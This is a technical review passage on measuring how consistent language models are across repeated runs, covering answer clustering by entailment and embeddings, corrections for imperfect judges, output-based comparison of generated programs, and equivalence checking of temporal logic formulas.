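| 1993 | {1993, early 1990s}, {around 1990} | 0.33 |

Here, the order of the runs determines whether they all count as agreeing, even though it has no bearing on how consistent the model is. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say that it was not noticeable in their data, where most cases were clear-cut. It is likely to matter more for long answers, which can partly overlap.

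Comparing every pair of answers and linking those that match removes the dependence on order. Answers linked directly or through others form one class, called a connected component. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) uses this method because its judge, a language model, may not be transitive. *VISTA* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, does the same with two-way entailment. This method requires more comparisons. Ten runs always need 45, while the greedy algorithm needs only nine if all the answers match.

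Connected components give the same classes whatever order the answers are compared in, but they can group answers that nobody would call the same. In the factory example, all three dates end up in one class. A longer chain of matches could put "around 1990" and "in 1999" in the same class.

A judge's mistakes also affect the two methods differently. Suppose all ten answers mean the same thing, and the judge independently recognises each matching pair 95% of the time. The greedy algorithm finds a single class only if all nine comparisons with the first answer succeed, which happens about 63% of the time. Connected components almost always find one class, because an answer that isn't linked to one of the others is usually linked to the rest.

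False matches cause larger errors with connected components than with the greedy algorithm. Suppose ten runs are split evenly between two answers, so that 25 pairs cross the divide. If the judge wrongly matches 2% of such pairs, there is about a 40% chance of at least one false link. A single false link merges the two classes and raises pairwise agreement from 0.44 to 1. In the greedy algorithm, a false match usually puts only one answer in the wrong class. *HEDGE* (2025), which also merges matching pairs, adds a filter for contradictions to keep opposite answers apart.

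A language model can also sort all the answers into classes in a single request. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) prompts the model for a list with one class number per answer, so every answer gets exactly one class. This guarantees valid classes, but they may be incorrect and could depend on the order in which the prompt lists the answers.

Someone who needs only pairwise agreement can skip grouping answers into classes and take the share of all pairs that the judge matched. In the factory example this is two out of three, or 0.67, regardless of order. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so one false match changes the score by only 1/45.

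### Extra detail and the case for factual equivalence

Two-way entailment separates answers whenever one contains information that the other lacks, as with "Halle" and "Halle, Germany". Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that two answers should instead count as equivalent if they state the same fact in reply to the question, whatever else they include. They also argue that researchers have focused on better ways to combine comparisons, while taking the comparison itself from tools built for other purposes.

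Their replacement is an encoder, a model that turns a text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing its meaning. The encoder processes the question together with each answer. Two answers match if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above 0.5. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1.

To train the encoder, Hoche and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 3,160 questions from Llama 3.1 8B, and a larger model marked each answer as correct or incorrect. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two correct answers and one incorrect one. Training moved the embeddings of two correct answers closer together and pushed the embedding of an incorrect answer to the same question away. They didn't need to label pairs as equivalent because they assumed that all correct answers to a question state the same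 fact. That assumption is reasonable for "Who wrote this book?" but not for "Name a continent", where "Asia" and "Africa" are both correct.

Hoche and colleagues compared the encoder with standard tools on three sets of 1,000 pairs. The table shows the average scores, which are estimated probabilities of entailment for the entailment model and cosine similarities for the other two.

| Pair of answers | Same fact? | Entailment model | Ordinary encoder | Trained encoder |
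|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct answers to a question | Yes | 0.29 | – | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and a bare name or phrase | Yes | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Correct sentence and a copy with the key fact changed | No | – | 0.91 | 0.45 |

A typical pair in the top row consists of the name Charles Darwin and a sentence that adds when he published *The Origin of Species*. The low entailment score supports the complaint about extra detail. But the test favours the new encoder because the pairs came from the same question collection and the same process as the encoder's training data.

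The larger test used six other models and six other datasets, in 18 combinations, with 20 answers per question. Switching to the new encoder raised the average AUROC from 0.61 to 0.73 for semantic entropy and from 0.61 to 0.72 for the count-based version. Across seven uncertainty scores, the switch improved 120 of 126 results. The new encoder was also about 30 times faster, because it processes each answer once instead of every pair of answers.

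The results are strong evidence that the comparison step matters for predicting errors, but weaker evidence that the classes match human judgement, which the study did not test directly. The averages in the table are close to the cutoff of 0.5, at 0.45 for contradictory pairs and 0.57 for equivalent pairs that differ in form, so some pairs must be misclassified unless the scores hardly vary. Raising the cutoff to 0.7 improved the count-based AUROC further, to 0.75, but it would probably separate many full sentences from short answers that state the same fact.

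To measure consistency, the rule must also match answers that give the same wrong answer in different words. The evidence that it does is one pair of sentences that both name Madrid as the capital of France, which scored 0.98. The encoder was never trained on two different wrong answers to the same question, so it is unclear how reliably it separates them. Because the rule relies on a similarity cutoff, it is still not transitive, so A can match B and B can match C without A matching C.

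Whether extra detail should count depends on how the answers will be used. Two answers that name Darwin but give different publication dates are equivalent for someone who asked only for the author, but not for someone who will copy the whole sentence into an encyclopedia. Researchers can write this choice into the judge's instructions. *VISTA* instructs its judge to ignore differences in wording and level of detail, and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* instructs its judge to ignore expressions of uncertainty. Under the second instruction, "I guess it's Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, which suits a test of facts but not a test of how confident a model sounds.

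### Why average similarity does not show how often the answer changed

Some studies report the average similarity of the answers' embeddings instead of grouping the answers into classes. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, DeepSeek read a published simulation study and answered 44 questions about how the study used data. Eight runs gave 28 pairs of answers to each question, and the average cosine similarity was 0.664, with a standard deviation of 0.175.

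As with the similarity scores for clinical notes, this average is not the share of pairs with the same answer. If A is that share, then:

Average similarity = A × (average for pairs with the same answer) + (1 − A) × (average for pairs with different answers)

The two averages on the right are unknown, and the estimated share of pairs with the same answer depends heavily on them. If pairs with the same answer average 0.70 and the others 0.50, a result of 0.664 means that 82% of pairs had the same answer. If the averages are 0.90 and 0.60, the same result means that only 21% did.

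Similarity scores may even be higher for contradictory answers than for equivalent ones. In tests by Hoche and colleagues, the ordinary encoder gave contradictory sentences an average similarity of 0.91 and equivalent answers in different forms an average of 0.36. A model that kept its sentence structure but changed the key fact would therefore look more consistent than one that gave the same fact in different forms.

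The extraction study's results by type of question have the same limitation. Answers to questions about what data the researchers used had an average cosine similarity of 0.750, while answers to questions about why they made a choice averaged 0.551. DeepSeek may have changed its explanations more often, or it may have varied the wording of the same explanations more. The study describes cosine similarity as a coarse indicator of shared topics and says that a low value does not necessarily mean disagreement. The highest score, 0.921, was for the publication reference, which leaves little room for rewording.

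### How closely automatic classes match human ones

McCabe and colleagues compared several clustering methods with human judgement. They prompted GPT-4-turbo to write questions with more than one correct answer, such as a request to name a piece of music by Beethoven. A person removed duplicates and questions with only one correct answer, which left 131. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person then grouped the answers by meaning.

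The table shows the share of pairs that each method classified as the person did, either as the same answer or as different answers. It separates questions where the person found several meanings from questions where all the answers meant the same thing.

| Method | Several meanings | One meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 80% |
| Two-way entailment, judged by a small specialised model | 85% | 89% |
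| Embeddings, distance limit 0.05 | 82% | 77% |
| Embeddings, distance limit 0.15 | 66% | 76% |
| Embeddings, no fixed limit | 69% | 60% |

Entailment did best here, but embeddings with a well-chosen limit came close. Embeddings were sensitive to that limit, and loosening it from 0.05 to 0.15 lowered performance by 16 percentage points on questions with several meanings. The specialised model worked well even without seeing the question, although Kuhn and colleagues considered the question essential. One person labelled the answers, which were mostly brief and came from one model, so the results may not apply to paragraphs.

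On the questions in the right-hand column, every pair was equivalent, so a score of 89% means that the method wrongly separated 11% of the pairs.

The effect on total agreement is larger. McCabe and colleagues also report normalised mutual information, a measure of overlap between two groupings. When the person found only one class, it is conventionally 1 if the method also found one class and 0 otherwise. It averaged 0.71 for GPT-4o-mini as judge and 0.61 for the specialised model. If they followed that convention, the two methods reported more than one answer on 29% and 39% of the questions where the model had been perfectly consistent.

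### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If the judge's error rates are known, we can calculate how they distort pairwise agreement. Let A be the true agreement, the share of pairs that are equivalent. Let s be the share of equivalent pairs that the judge labels equivalent, and t the share of non-equivalent pairs that it labels non-equivalent.

The judge reports a match in two situations. It correctly matches a share s of the equivalent pairs, which contributes sA. It also wrongly matches a share 1 − t of the different pairs, which make up 1 − A of the total. Adding the two gives:

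Observed agreement = sA + (1 − t)(1 − A)

With A = 0.90, s = 0.95 and t = 0.90, the observed agreement is 0.855 + 0.010 = 0.865. The model looks less consistent than it is, because the missed matches outnumber the false ones.

The balance between the two kinds of error depends on the model's true agreement. With the same judge, measured agreement would be 0.95 for a perfectly consistent model and 0.355 for one with a true agreement of 0.30. The errors cancel out when true agreement is about 0.67. They also shrink differences between models, so a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 8.5.

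Solving the equation for A gives the correction:

A = (observed agreement + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

In the example this is 0.765 / 0.85 = 0.90. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It depends on several assumptions:

- **The error rates fit the data.** The values of s and t must come from the same kind of questions, answers and settings as the study. The fall in accuracy at high temperature that Kuhn and colleagues found shows how far they can shift.
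- **The judge is better than chance.** The sum s + t must be greater than 1. If it is close to 1, small errors in either rate change the result enormously.
- **The score uses the judge's decisions on pairs.** Greedy clustering and connected components change some of those decisions, so the error rates no longer apply. A researcher who scores the final classes has to measure s and t on the final classes too.
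- **The human labels are right.** If people disagree about which answers are equivalent, the correction can only reproduce the view of those who did the labelling.

The correction requires more than the judge's overall accuracy. In the example, the judge is right on 94.5% of pairs. A judge with s = 1 and t = 0.45 would be just as accurate on the same data but would give an agreement of 0.955 instead of 0.865. The true agreement lies between the two. The accuracy figures that Kuhn and colleagues report therefore cannot show how far their entailment check would distort an agreement score, or in which direction.

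Researchers can estimate both rates by labeling a sample of pairs by hand. When a model is highly consistent, a random sample will contain few pairs of different answers (about 30 out of 300 if the true agreement is 0.90), so the estimate of t will be rough. In the example, however, an error of 10 percentage points in t changes the corrected agreement by only about one point, while the same error in s changes it by roughly ten. For a highly consistent model, it is therefore more important to know how often the judge misses a match than how often it wrongly matches different answers.

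The correction works best on an average over many questions. It can give impossible results for a single question, such as an agreement above 1. If all five runs match, the observed agreement is 1 and the corrected value is 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06.

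## Computer programs compared by what they output

Researchers can test a program written by a model by running it. Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every valid input. For example, one program might add up the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another calculates n(n + 1)/2. Their output is the same for every positive n, even though the code is different. A small change in code can also change the output, such as replacing a single "<" with "<=".

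No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. If one existed, it could also determine whether any given program P eventually finishes, by comparing a program that runs P and then outputs 0 with one that outputs 0 immediately. These two are equivalent exactly when P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether programs finish. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

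Many individual cases are still easy to settle. A single input with different outputs proves that two programs differ, and a mathematical proof can sometimes show that they are equivalent. If both programs always finish and the number of inputs is finite, trying every input would in principle settle the question. But a program that takes two 32-bit integers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. A computer can always decide equivalence for some kinds of logic formulas.

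Every practical consistency score for programs therefore uses a substitute for equivalence. The usual one is to run all the programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Suppose a model writes five programs to find the largest even number in a list:

| Run | Output for [3, 8, 4] | Output for [−2, −6] | Output for [1, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −2 | None |
| 2 | 8 | −2 | None |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
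| 4 | 8 | −2 | Error |
| 5 | 8 | −2 | None |

Programs with identical rows of outputs form an answer class. This rule is transitive, unlike many rules for free text, as long as each program always gives the same output for the same input.

The score depends on which inputs the researcher chooses. With only the first list, all five programs match and pairwise agreement is 1. Adding the second list exposes a mistake in run 3, which starts its search from 0, and agreement falls to 0.6. Adding the third lowers it to 0.3. But if the task only allows lists that contain an even number, the third list is not a valid input and 0.6 is the right score.

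If every test input is valid, tests never separate equivalent programs, because those programs always produce the same outputs. Tests can miss a difference between programs that are not equivalent, so agreement measured this way is at least as high as the true agreement among the programs.

### Fixed tests

An early large study used the tests that come with programming benchmarks. In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 for five programs for each of 829 problems. Their output equivalence rate is the share of a problem's tests on which all five programs give the same output. They also calculated the rate for each pair of programs and averaged the results. The table shows both measures at temperature 1.

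| Benchmark | Problems | Average tests per problem | All five outputs match | Two outputs match | Problems where all five never match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 165 | 204 | 9% | 27% | 76% |
| APPS | 500 | 80 | 27% | 47% | 51% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 9 | 39% | 67% | 48% |

The model is several generations old, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. The study's scoring method still matters for reading other work.

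If four of the five programs are equivalent and the fifth adds an extra line to every output, the rate for all five is zero, even though 60% of the pairs match. Ouyang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they interpret a rate of zero as a sign that the five programs behave completely differently. The last column is also hard to compare across benchmarks, because a problem with nine tests has fewer chances to produce a match than one with 204.

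The rate for pairs differs from pairwise agreement between whole programs. Two programs that match on 95 of 100 tests contribute 0.95 to the average rate but nothing to pairwise agreement, because they belong to different answer classes.

Comparing outputs also requires a rule for programs that fail. Ouyang and colleagues counted two failures as the same output if the error messages were the same, including when both programs exceeded the three-second time limit. When they counted only matches between normal outputs, the pair rate on CodeContests fell from 27% to 19%, so part of the measured agreement came from programs that failed in the same way.

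Lowering the temperature made the programs more consistent but hardly more correct. On CodeContests, the rate at which all five programs gave the same output rose from 9% at temperature 1 to 18% at 0.5 and 37% at zero. The average share of tests that a program passed stayed at 15% to 16%.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?*, found much less variation at temperature zero. They had an earlier version of GPT-3.5 solve 18 problems in five programming languages, ten times each. All ten programs were identical in 89 of the 90 combinations of problem and language. The cause of the difference between the two studies is unclear, because they used different model versions and problems, and the providers' servers may have behaved differently.

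Newer models still vary from run to run on hard tasks. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents rebuild electronic circuits by experimenting with their pins. In the basic version of the test, GPT-6 Astra passed 28% of the 18 tasks in both of its two runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 33% in both. These figures reflect ability as well as consistency, because a model that fails a task twice is also consistent. The average gap between the two runs' scores is better evidence of variation, and it was about 15 or 16 percentage points for both models. This gap can also mislead, since two weaker models had small gaps only because they scored close to zero both times.

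### Inputs generated for the comparison

Most real programming requests don't come with a set of tests. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, have a language model write the inputs instead. Their method has five steps:

1. Generate many programs from the same prompt.
2. Ask a model for a varied set of valid inputs, without the expected outputs.
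3. Run every program on every input in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little damage.
4. Group the programs whose outputs are identical on all the inputs.
5. Return a program from the largest group if the group's share of all programs reaches a chosen threshold. Otherwise, return no answer.

Leaving out the expected outputs avoids one source of error, because the model can help test whether two solutions match without solving the problem correctly.

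Ravuri and Amarasinghe call the largest group's share an exact confidence estimate. The comparison of outputs is exact, but the share is still an estimate, for three reasons:

- **The sample is finite.** If 60 of 100 programs belong to one group, the true probability of that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%.
- **The inputs are finite.** Programs that differ only on untested inputs end up in the same group, which makes the share too high.
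- **The method picks the largest group after seeing the results.** As with any largest observed share, this tends to overestimate the probability of the most common answer.

Ravuri and Amarasinghe's theoretical guarantee is that, with 100 programs, a group whose true share is 0.2 below the threshold has at most about a one in a million chance of an observed share that reaches it. But their formula gives a bound this low only when the true share is below about 0.12 or above about 0.74. For a true share of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.6, it gives about one in 3,300. The bound also concerns only how common a program's behaviour is, not whether the program is correct.

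The experiments used GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, about 65% of individual programs were wrong. The method returned only programs from large groups. It answered about 37% of the problems, and 2% of those answers were wrong. These results exclude seven problems that accept several different outputs. The researchers chose the threshold using the same problems they reported results on, so the error rate on new problems could be higher.

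The LiveCodeBench experiment also pooled 50 programs from each of the two models. The largest group's share therefore describes the mixture and doesn't show how consistent either model is alone. If each model always wrote the same program, but the two models' programs produced different outputs, the share would be only 50%.

### How often tests miss a difference

Suppose two programs give different outputs on a fraction δ of inputs. Each random test misses the difference with probability 1 − δ, so m independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − δ)^m. If the programs differ on 1% of inputs, 100 tests all miss the difference with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

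| Inputs on which the programs differ | Missed by 10 tests | Missed by 100 tests | Missed by 1,000 tests | Tests needed for a chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.00003 | Almost 0 | 29 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 2,995 |

A missed difference can greatly raise the consistency score. Suppose ten runs split evenly between these two programs, which differ on 1% of inputs. True pairwise agreement is 0.44. With 100 random tests, there is a 37% chance that all ten runs appear equivalent and the score is 1. The tests separate either all 25 mismatched pairs or none of them, because every pair is compared on the same inputs. Adding more inputs makes this error less likely, whereas generating more programs doesn't help.

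The calculation assumes that the tests are random draws from the same inputs that define δ. Inputs written by a model don't meet this assumption. They may work better than random ones if the model targets unusual cases such as empty lists and negative numbers, or worse if it misses the same unusual case in both the programs and the tests.

A difference on 1% of inputs may not matter much in practice. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures incoherence, the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs on a random input. If a model is equally likely to write either of the two programs above, its non-replicability is 0.5, because two runs produce different programs half the time. Its incoherence is only 0.005, because those programs give different outputs on only 1% of inputs.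 Incoherence suits someone who will use a program on ordinary inputs. Non-replicability is more relevant if any difference could cause trouble, for example when one program must replace another in a payment system.

*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) groups programs by their outputs, then takes into account how far apart the groups are.

If each input has only one correct output, incoherence also sets a lower bound on the error rate. Two programs that disagree cannot both be right, and the chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most twice the chance that a single program is wrong. Incoherence is therefore at most twice the error rate, so an incoherence of 0.10 implies an error rate of at least 0.05.

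To conclude with 95% confidence that incoherence is no more than 1%, a researcher would need 299 comparisons without a disagreement, each with a new input and two newly generated programs. This requires 598 programs for one task. To save money, Valentin and colleagues generate a fixed set of programs, usually ten, and reuse them with many inputs. However many inputs they use, they get precise information only about those programs, and less about what the model would write next.

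The tests covered 16 models and two benchmarks of short Python tasks. Comparing the outputs of ten programs per task revealed a disagreement on about two-thirds of the tasks where the model made errors. Generating 50 programs raised that share by eight percentage points. On the remaining tasks, the programs contained errors but their outputs agreed.

### When every program makes the same mistake

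Programs can agree because they all misread the request in the same way. In one HumanEval task, a program has to build an arithmetic expression from a list of numbers and a list of operations, then evaluate it. For 2 + 3 × 4 − 5, the correct result is 9, because multiplication comes first. A program that works from left to right gets 15.

This was one of four HumanEval tasks on which Ravuri and Amarasinghe found a large group of matching but incorrect programs. When they added a sentence to the prompt telling GPT-4o to respect the order of operations, it produced correct programs with high agreement. Adding one clarifying sentence also fixed each of the other three tasks.

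More samples or better tests would not have revealed these self-consistent errors, because the programs really did behave alike.

Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, measured how often two small models make such errors. They generated six programs for each of LiveCodeBench's easy problems and looked at the problems where at least three programs were wrong. At least five of the six programs belonged to the same incorrect group on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B.

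Combining three programs from each model lowered the figure to 6%, because the models tended to make different mistakes. Mixing models therefore helps detect errors, but it does not measure the consistency of one model. If each model wrote three equivalent programs but the two groups gave different outputs, pairwise agreement would be 0.4, even though both models were perfectly consistent.

Shared mistakes also weaken theoretical arguments that the largest group is probably correct. *UCoder* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves such a result by assuming that two incorrect programs match on any one test with probability at most p, where p is less than 1. With 100 programs and 100 tests, its formula gives a guarantee only if p is below about 0.91. Programs that share a misreading match on nearly every test, so p is close to 1.

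Their grouping rule is also looser than comparing outputs, because it records only which tests each program passes. If the correct answer is 9, a program that returns 15 and one that returns 200 both fail, so the rule treats them as the same on that test. This overstates how consistent a model is when it is wrong, though it matters less for finding correct programs.

### A language model as judge

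Sometimes researchers can't run the programs, for example because the programs need a private database or unavailable software. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) studied how to compare programs without running them. They used five models from OpenAI and Google, and 1,711 problems: 1,055 in Python, 386 in Java and 270 in SQL, a language for querying databases. For each problem, a model wrote one program by always choosing the most likely token and ten more by sampling at temperature 1.

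The team first grouped the programs with an entailment model of the kind used to group free-text answers. On more than 80% of Python and SQL problems, it put all 11 programs in one class, so the language models appeared almost perfectly consistent even when their programs behaved differently. This isn't surprising, because entailment models are trained on ordinary sentences, not code.

Bouchard and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether two programs would produce the same outputs for all valid inputs. They grouped the programs with a greedy algorithm and calculated functional entropy, which is semantic entropy with programs grouped by functional equivalence. They also counted the groups and measured how many of the ten sampled programs matched the first one. Unlike pairwise agreement, this last score ignores whether the sampled programs match one another.

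For each Python and SQL benchmark, the researchers checked the judge by running programs from the most accurate and least accurate models. The table shows two kinds of error.

| Programs | Classes in which all members gave the same result | Matching programs that the judge separated from the main class |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 10.3% |
| Python, GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 17.9% |
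| SQL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | Up to 45.1% |
| SQL, GPT-4o mini | 93.1% | Up to 42.4% |

The middle column shows the judge's precision, which was between 93% and 97%, so the judge seldom grouped programs that gave different results when run. This check was weaker for SQL, where the researchers compared only whether each query passed or failed. The right column shows that the judge missed many matches. These figures are approximate upper limits, because programs that match on a finite set of tests may still differ on other inputs.

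Missed matches can lower a consistency score substantially. If 11 programs are equivalent but the judge puts two of them each in its own class, pairwise agreement falls from 1 to 0.65. Bouchard and colleagues describe this error as conservative because it makes the model look less certain than it is. The error may be acceptable in a warning system, but it biases a measure of consistency. Correcting it with the judge-error formula requires more than the judge's precision.

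The study's main result is that the new scores ranked first in 11 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. These rankings measure how well a score predicts whether a program is correct, not how accurately it describes the model's consistency. A score can predict correctness well while describing consistency poorly. For GPT-4o mini on SQL, counting the judge's classes gave an AUROC of 0.84, the best SQL result in the study, although the judge may have separated up to 42% of the correct queries from the main class.

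A judge can also change its verdict between runs. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 18% of 900 pairs of programs when it judged each pair three times. In a two-to-one split, two of the three possible pairs of verdicts disagree, so two single verdicts on the same programs would differ about 12% of the time. A majority vote over several verdicts reduces this variation but doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes consistently.

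Bouchard and colleagues recommend running the programs when good tests and a safe environment are available. They suggest that researchers could also combine the two methods by letting a model propose groups and running tests only on the uncertain cases.

### Properties that output tests miss

Two programs can return the same outputs and still have different effects. Whether that difference counts as part of their function depends on how someone will use them.

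**Running time** matters when the user has a deadline or the inputs are large. Two sorting programs may both seem instant on a list of ten names, while only one can handle ten million. In the LiveCodeBench experiment, excessive running time was the main problem on 52 of 219 tasks, and Ravuri and Amarasinghe say they did not design their method to catch it. Liu and colleagues found that programs generated from the same prompt varied in running time. At temperature 0.7, ten attempts at one problem in C produced one correct program, four with wrong answers, four that were too slow and one that did not compile.

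A researcher can include running time in the comparison by setting a limit and treating "too slow" as an output. The limit should match the real use, and the computer should run nothing else during the test. Otherwise, a program that takes almost exactly the time allowed may pass once and fail the next time, which would look like a difference between two runs of the model.

**Side effects** are changes that a program makes besides returning an output. One program might sort a copy of a list, while another sorts the original. Both return the same sorted list, but the second also changes data that other parts of the software may still need in the old order. Other side effects include deleting files, sending messages and updating databases. Side effects count as part of what a program does whenever a person or other software depends on what it changes. To compare side effects, a test has to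 record the state of the data and files after each run as well as the returned value.

Security often depends on inputs that ordinary tests leave out. Suppose two programs look up customers by name, and one of them inserts whatever the user types directly into a database command. Both work for normal names, but an attacker could type text that makes the unsafe program reveal or delete records. If the program will be open to the public, it has to handle hostile inputs, so the two programs are not equivalent. The difference may not matter if the program will only process a fixed list of names that someone has already checked.

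Some weaknesses don't show up in a program's output, so researchers also use tools that inspect the code or monitor its use of memory. Liu and colleagues used one such tool and found that three of seven C programs generated from the same prompt did not check whether a request for memory had failed. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) generates three C++ programs per model and task to test whether security flaws recur across runs.

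Comparing outputs can also be too strict. Some tasks accept several answers, such as any route of the shortest length, so two correct programs may return different routes, and exact comparison puts them in separate classes. If any shortest route will do, the test should check that each route is valid and compare only the lengths. The difference is a real inconsistency if another system will store the route and needs the same one next time.

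## Logic formulas written in different but equivalent ways

Logic formulas can be easier to compare than programs, because for some kinds of logic a computer can always decide whether two formulas are equivalent. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) compared the structure of formulas rather than checking whether they were equivalent, and the model that was right most often had the lowest consistency score.

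The models in the study translated software requirements into linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing how a system may behave over time. Engineers write requirements in LTL so that software can check a system's design against them. An LTL formula contains propositions, which are statements such as "the alarm is sounding" that are true or false at each step. It connects them with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and with operators for time:

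- **Always a:** a is true now and at every later step.
- **Eventually a:** a is true now or at some later step.
- **Next a:** a is true at the next step.
- **a until b:** b becomes true at some point, and a is true at every step before that.

A trace is an infinite sequence of steps, each with the set of propositions that are true at that step. *A11yLTLNav* (2026) gives the example of a stoplight that alternates between red and green forever. This trace satisfies "always (red or green)" and "always (red implies next green)", but not "always red". Two formulas are equivalent if exactly the same traces satisfy both.

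### Comparing formulas by structure

Newcomb and Ochoa chose 15 requirements of varying difficulty from seven documents in PURE, a public collection of software requirements. Six models translated each requirement in five separate sessions, producing 450 formulas. The prompt included two worked examples, but the models chose their own propositions. Newcomb and Ochoa judged every formula by hand and accepted any that captured the requirement's meaning, whatever its form.

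Their rule for consistency was stricter and counted two formulas as the same only if they had the same structure, ignoring redundant parentheses and the names of the propositions. They ignored the names because models often used different letters in different sessions.

For example, "always (a implies b)" and "always (not a, or b)" are equivalent, because each rules out only steps where a is true and b is false. But they have different structures, so the rule puts them in different answer classes. The study's research question defines sameness as both syntactic and semantic equivalence, but the rule tests only structure.

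The consistency score is pairwise agreement. Five formulas make ten pairs, and there are only seven possible scores for one requirement:

| Score | Sizes of the answer classes | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 4, 1 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 3, 2 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 3, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 2, 2, 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

With five runs, a single formula with a different structure lowers the score from 1 to 0.6, and no score in between is possible. Each score corresponds to only one set of class sizes, so readers can work out how the runs split from the score for one requirement.

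An average over 15 requirements hides this information. A model would average 0.37 if it scored 0.4 on eleven requirements and 0.3 on four, or if it scored 1 on five, 0.6 on one and 0 on nine.

### The most accurate model had the lowest score

The table shows the share of formulas that were correct and the average consistency score for each model.

| Model | Correct formulas | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
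| GPT 5.2 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5-mini | 0.63 | 0.43 |

Newcomb and Ochoa explain that GPT 5.2 sometimes wrote equivalent formulas in different forms, which partly accounts for its low score. They don't say how often this happened, but their published averages give some indication.

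GPT 5.2 had a 0.90 chance of getting at least one of three runs correct, and it got at least one of the five runs correct on 0.93 of the requirements. Only one set of counts fits these two figures and the 0.83 in the table. All five formulas must have been correct on eleven requirements, and the other four requirements must have had four, two, one and zero correct formulas.

The eleven requirements for which every formula was correct give 110 pairs of correct formulas. A consistency score of 0.37 means that at most 56 of the 150 pairs across all requirements had the same structure. Therefore, in at least 54 of the 110 correct pairs, the two formulas had different structures, and these pairs made up more than half of GPT 5.2's mismatches. The counts may be slightly off, because the study's results add up to 336 correct formulas when grouped by requirement but 333 when grouped by model.

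Newcomb and Ochoa conclude that consistency is unrelated to performance, but six models are too few to establish this. The conclusion could also apply only to consistency of structure, because if correct formulas for the same requirement are equivalent, a model that is nearly always correct must also be consistent in meaning.

They also argue that a uniform structure is still useful because it makes formulas easier to audit, compare and use in later work. This is a good reason to measure structure when people review formulas by eye, since they have to work out whether a formula written in a new form means the same as the last one. Uniform structure matters less if software can confirm that a new formula is equivalent to one an engineer has already approved, because the engineer can then keep using the approved version.

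The choice of matching rule can change accuracy scores just as much. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 72 queries for a verification tool and compared them with queries written by people. 34.7% matched character for character, but 77.8% were correct when equivalent versions also counted. One common difference was writing "A implies B" as "not A, or B". Some of the increase does not come from strict logical equivalence, because a language model judged the queries and its instructions allowed small differences in time limits.

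### Checking equivalence by machine

LTL is one of the logics for which a computer can always decide equivalence. Spot's *Testing the equivalence of two formulas* explains how Spot, a software library for temporal logic, does it. Call the formulas f and g:

1. Convert f, g, "not f" and "not g" into automata. Each automaton has a finite number of states and accepts exactly the traces that satisfy its formula.
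2. Combine the automata for f and "not g" into one that accepts only traces that satisfy f but not g.
3. Combine the automata for g and "not f" in the same way.
4. Check whether either combined automaton accepts any trace. If neither does, the formulas are equivalent.

The check always finishes, even though traces are infinite. If an automaton with finitely many states accepts any trace, it also accepts one that eventually repeats one loop forever. The software therefore only has to search a finite diagram for a suitable loop.

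For "always (a implies b)" and "always (not a, or b)", both combined automata are empty. A trace that satisfied only one formula would need a step where a is true and b is false, but such a step violates both.

A less obvious example from Spot is that "(a until b) until a" is equivalent to "b until a". While a is still false, "a until b" can hold only if b is true, so both formulas require b to be true at every step until a becomes true.

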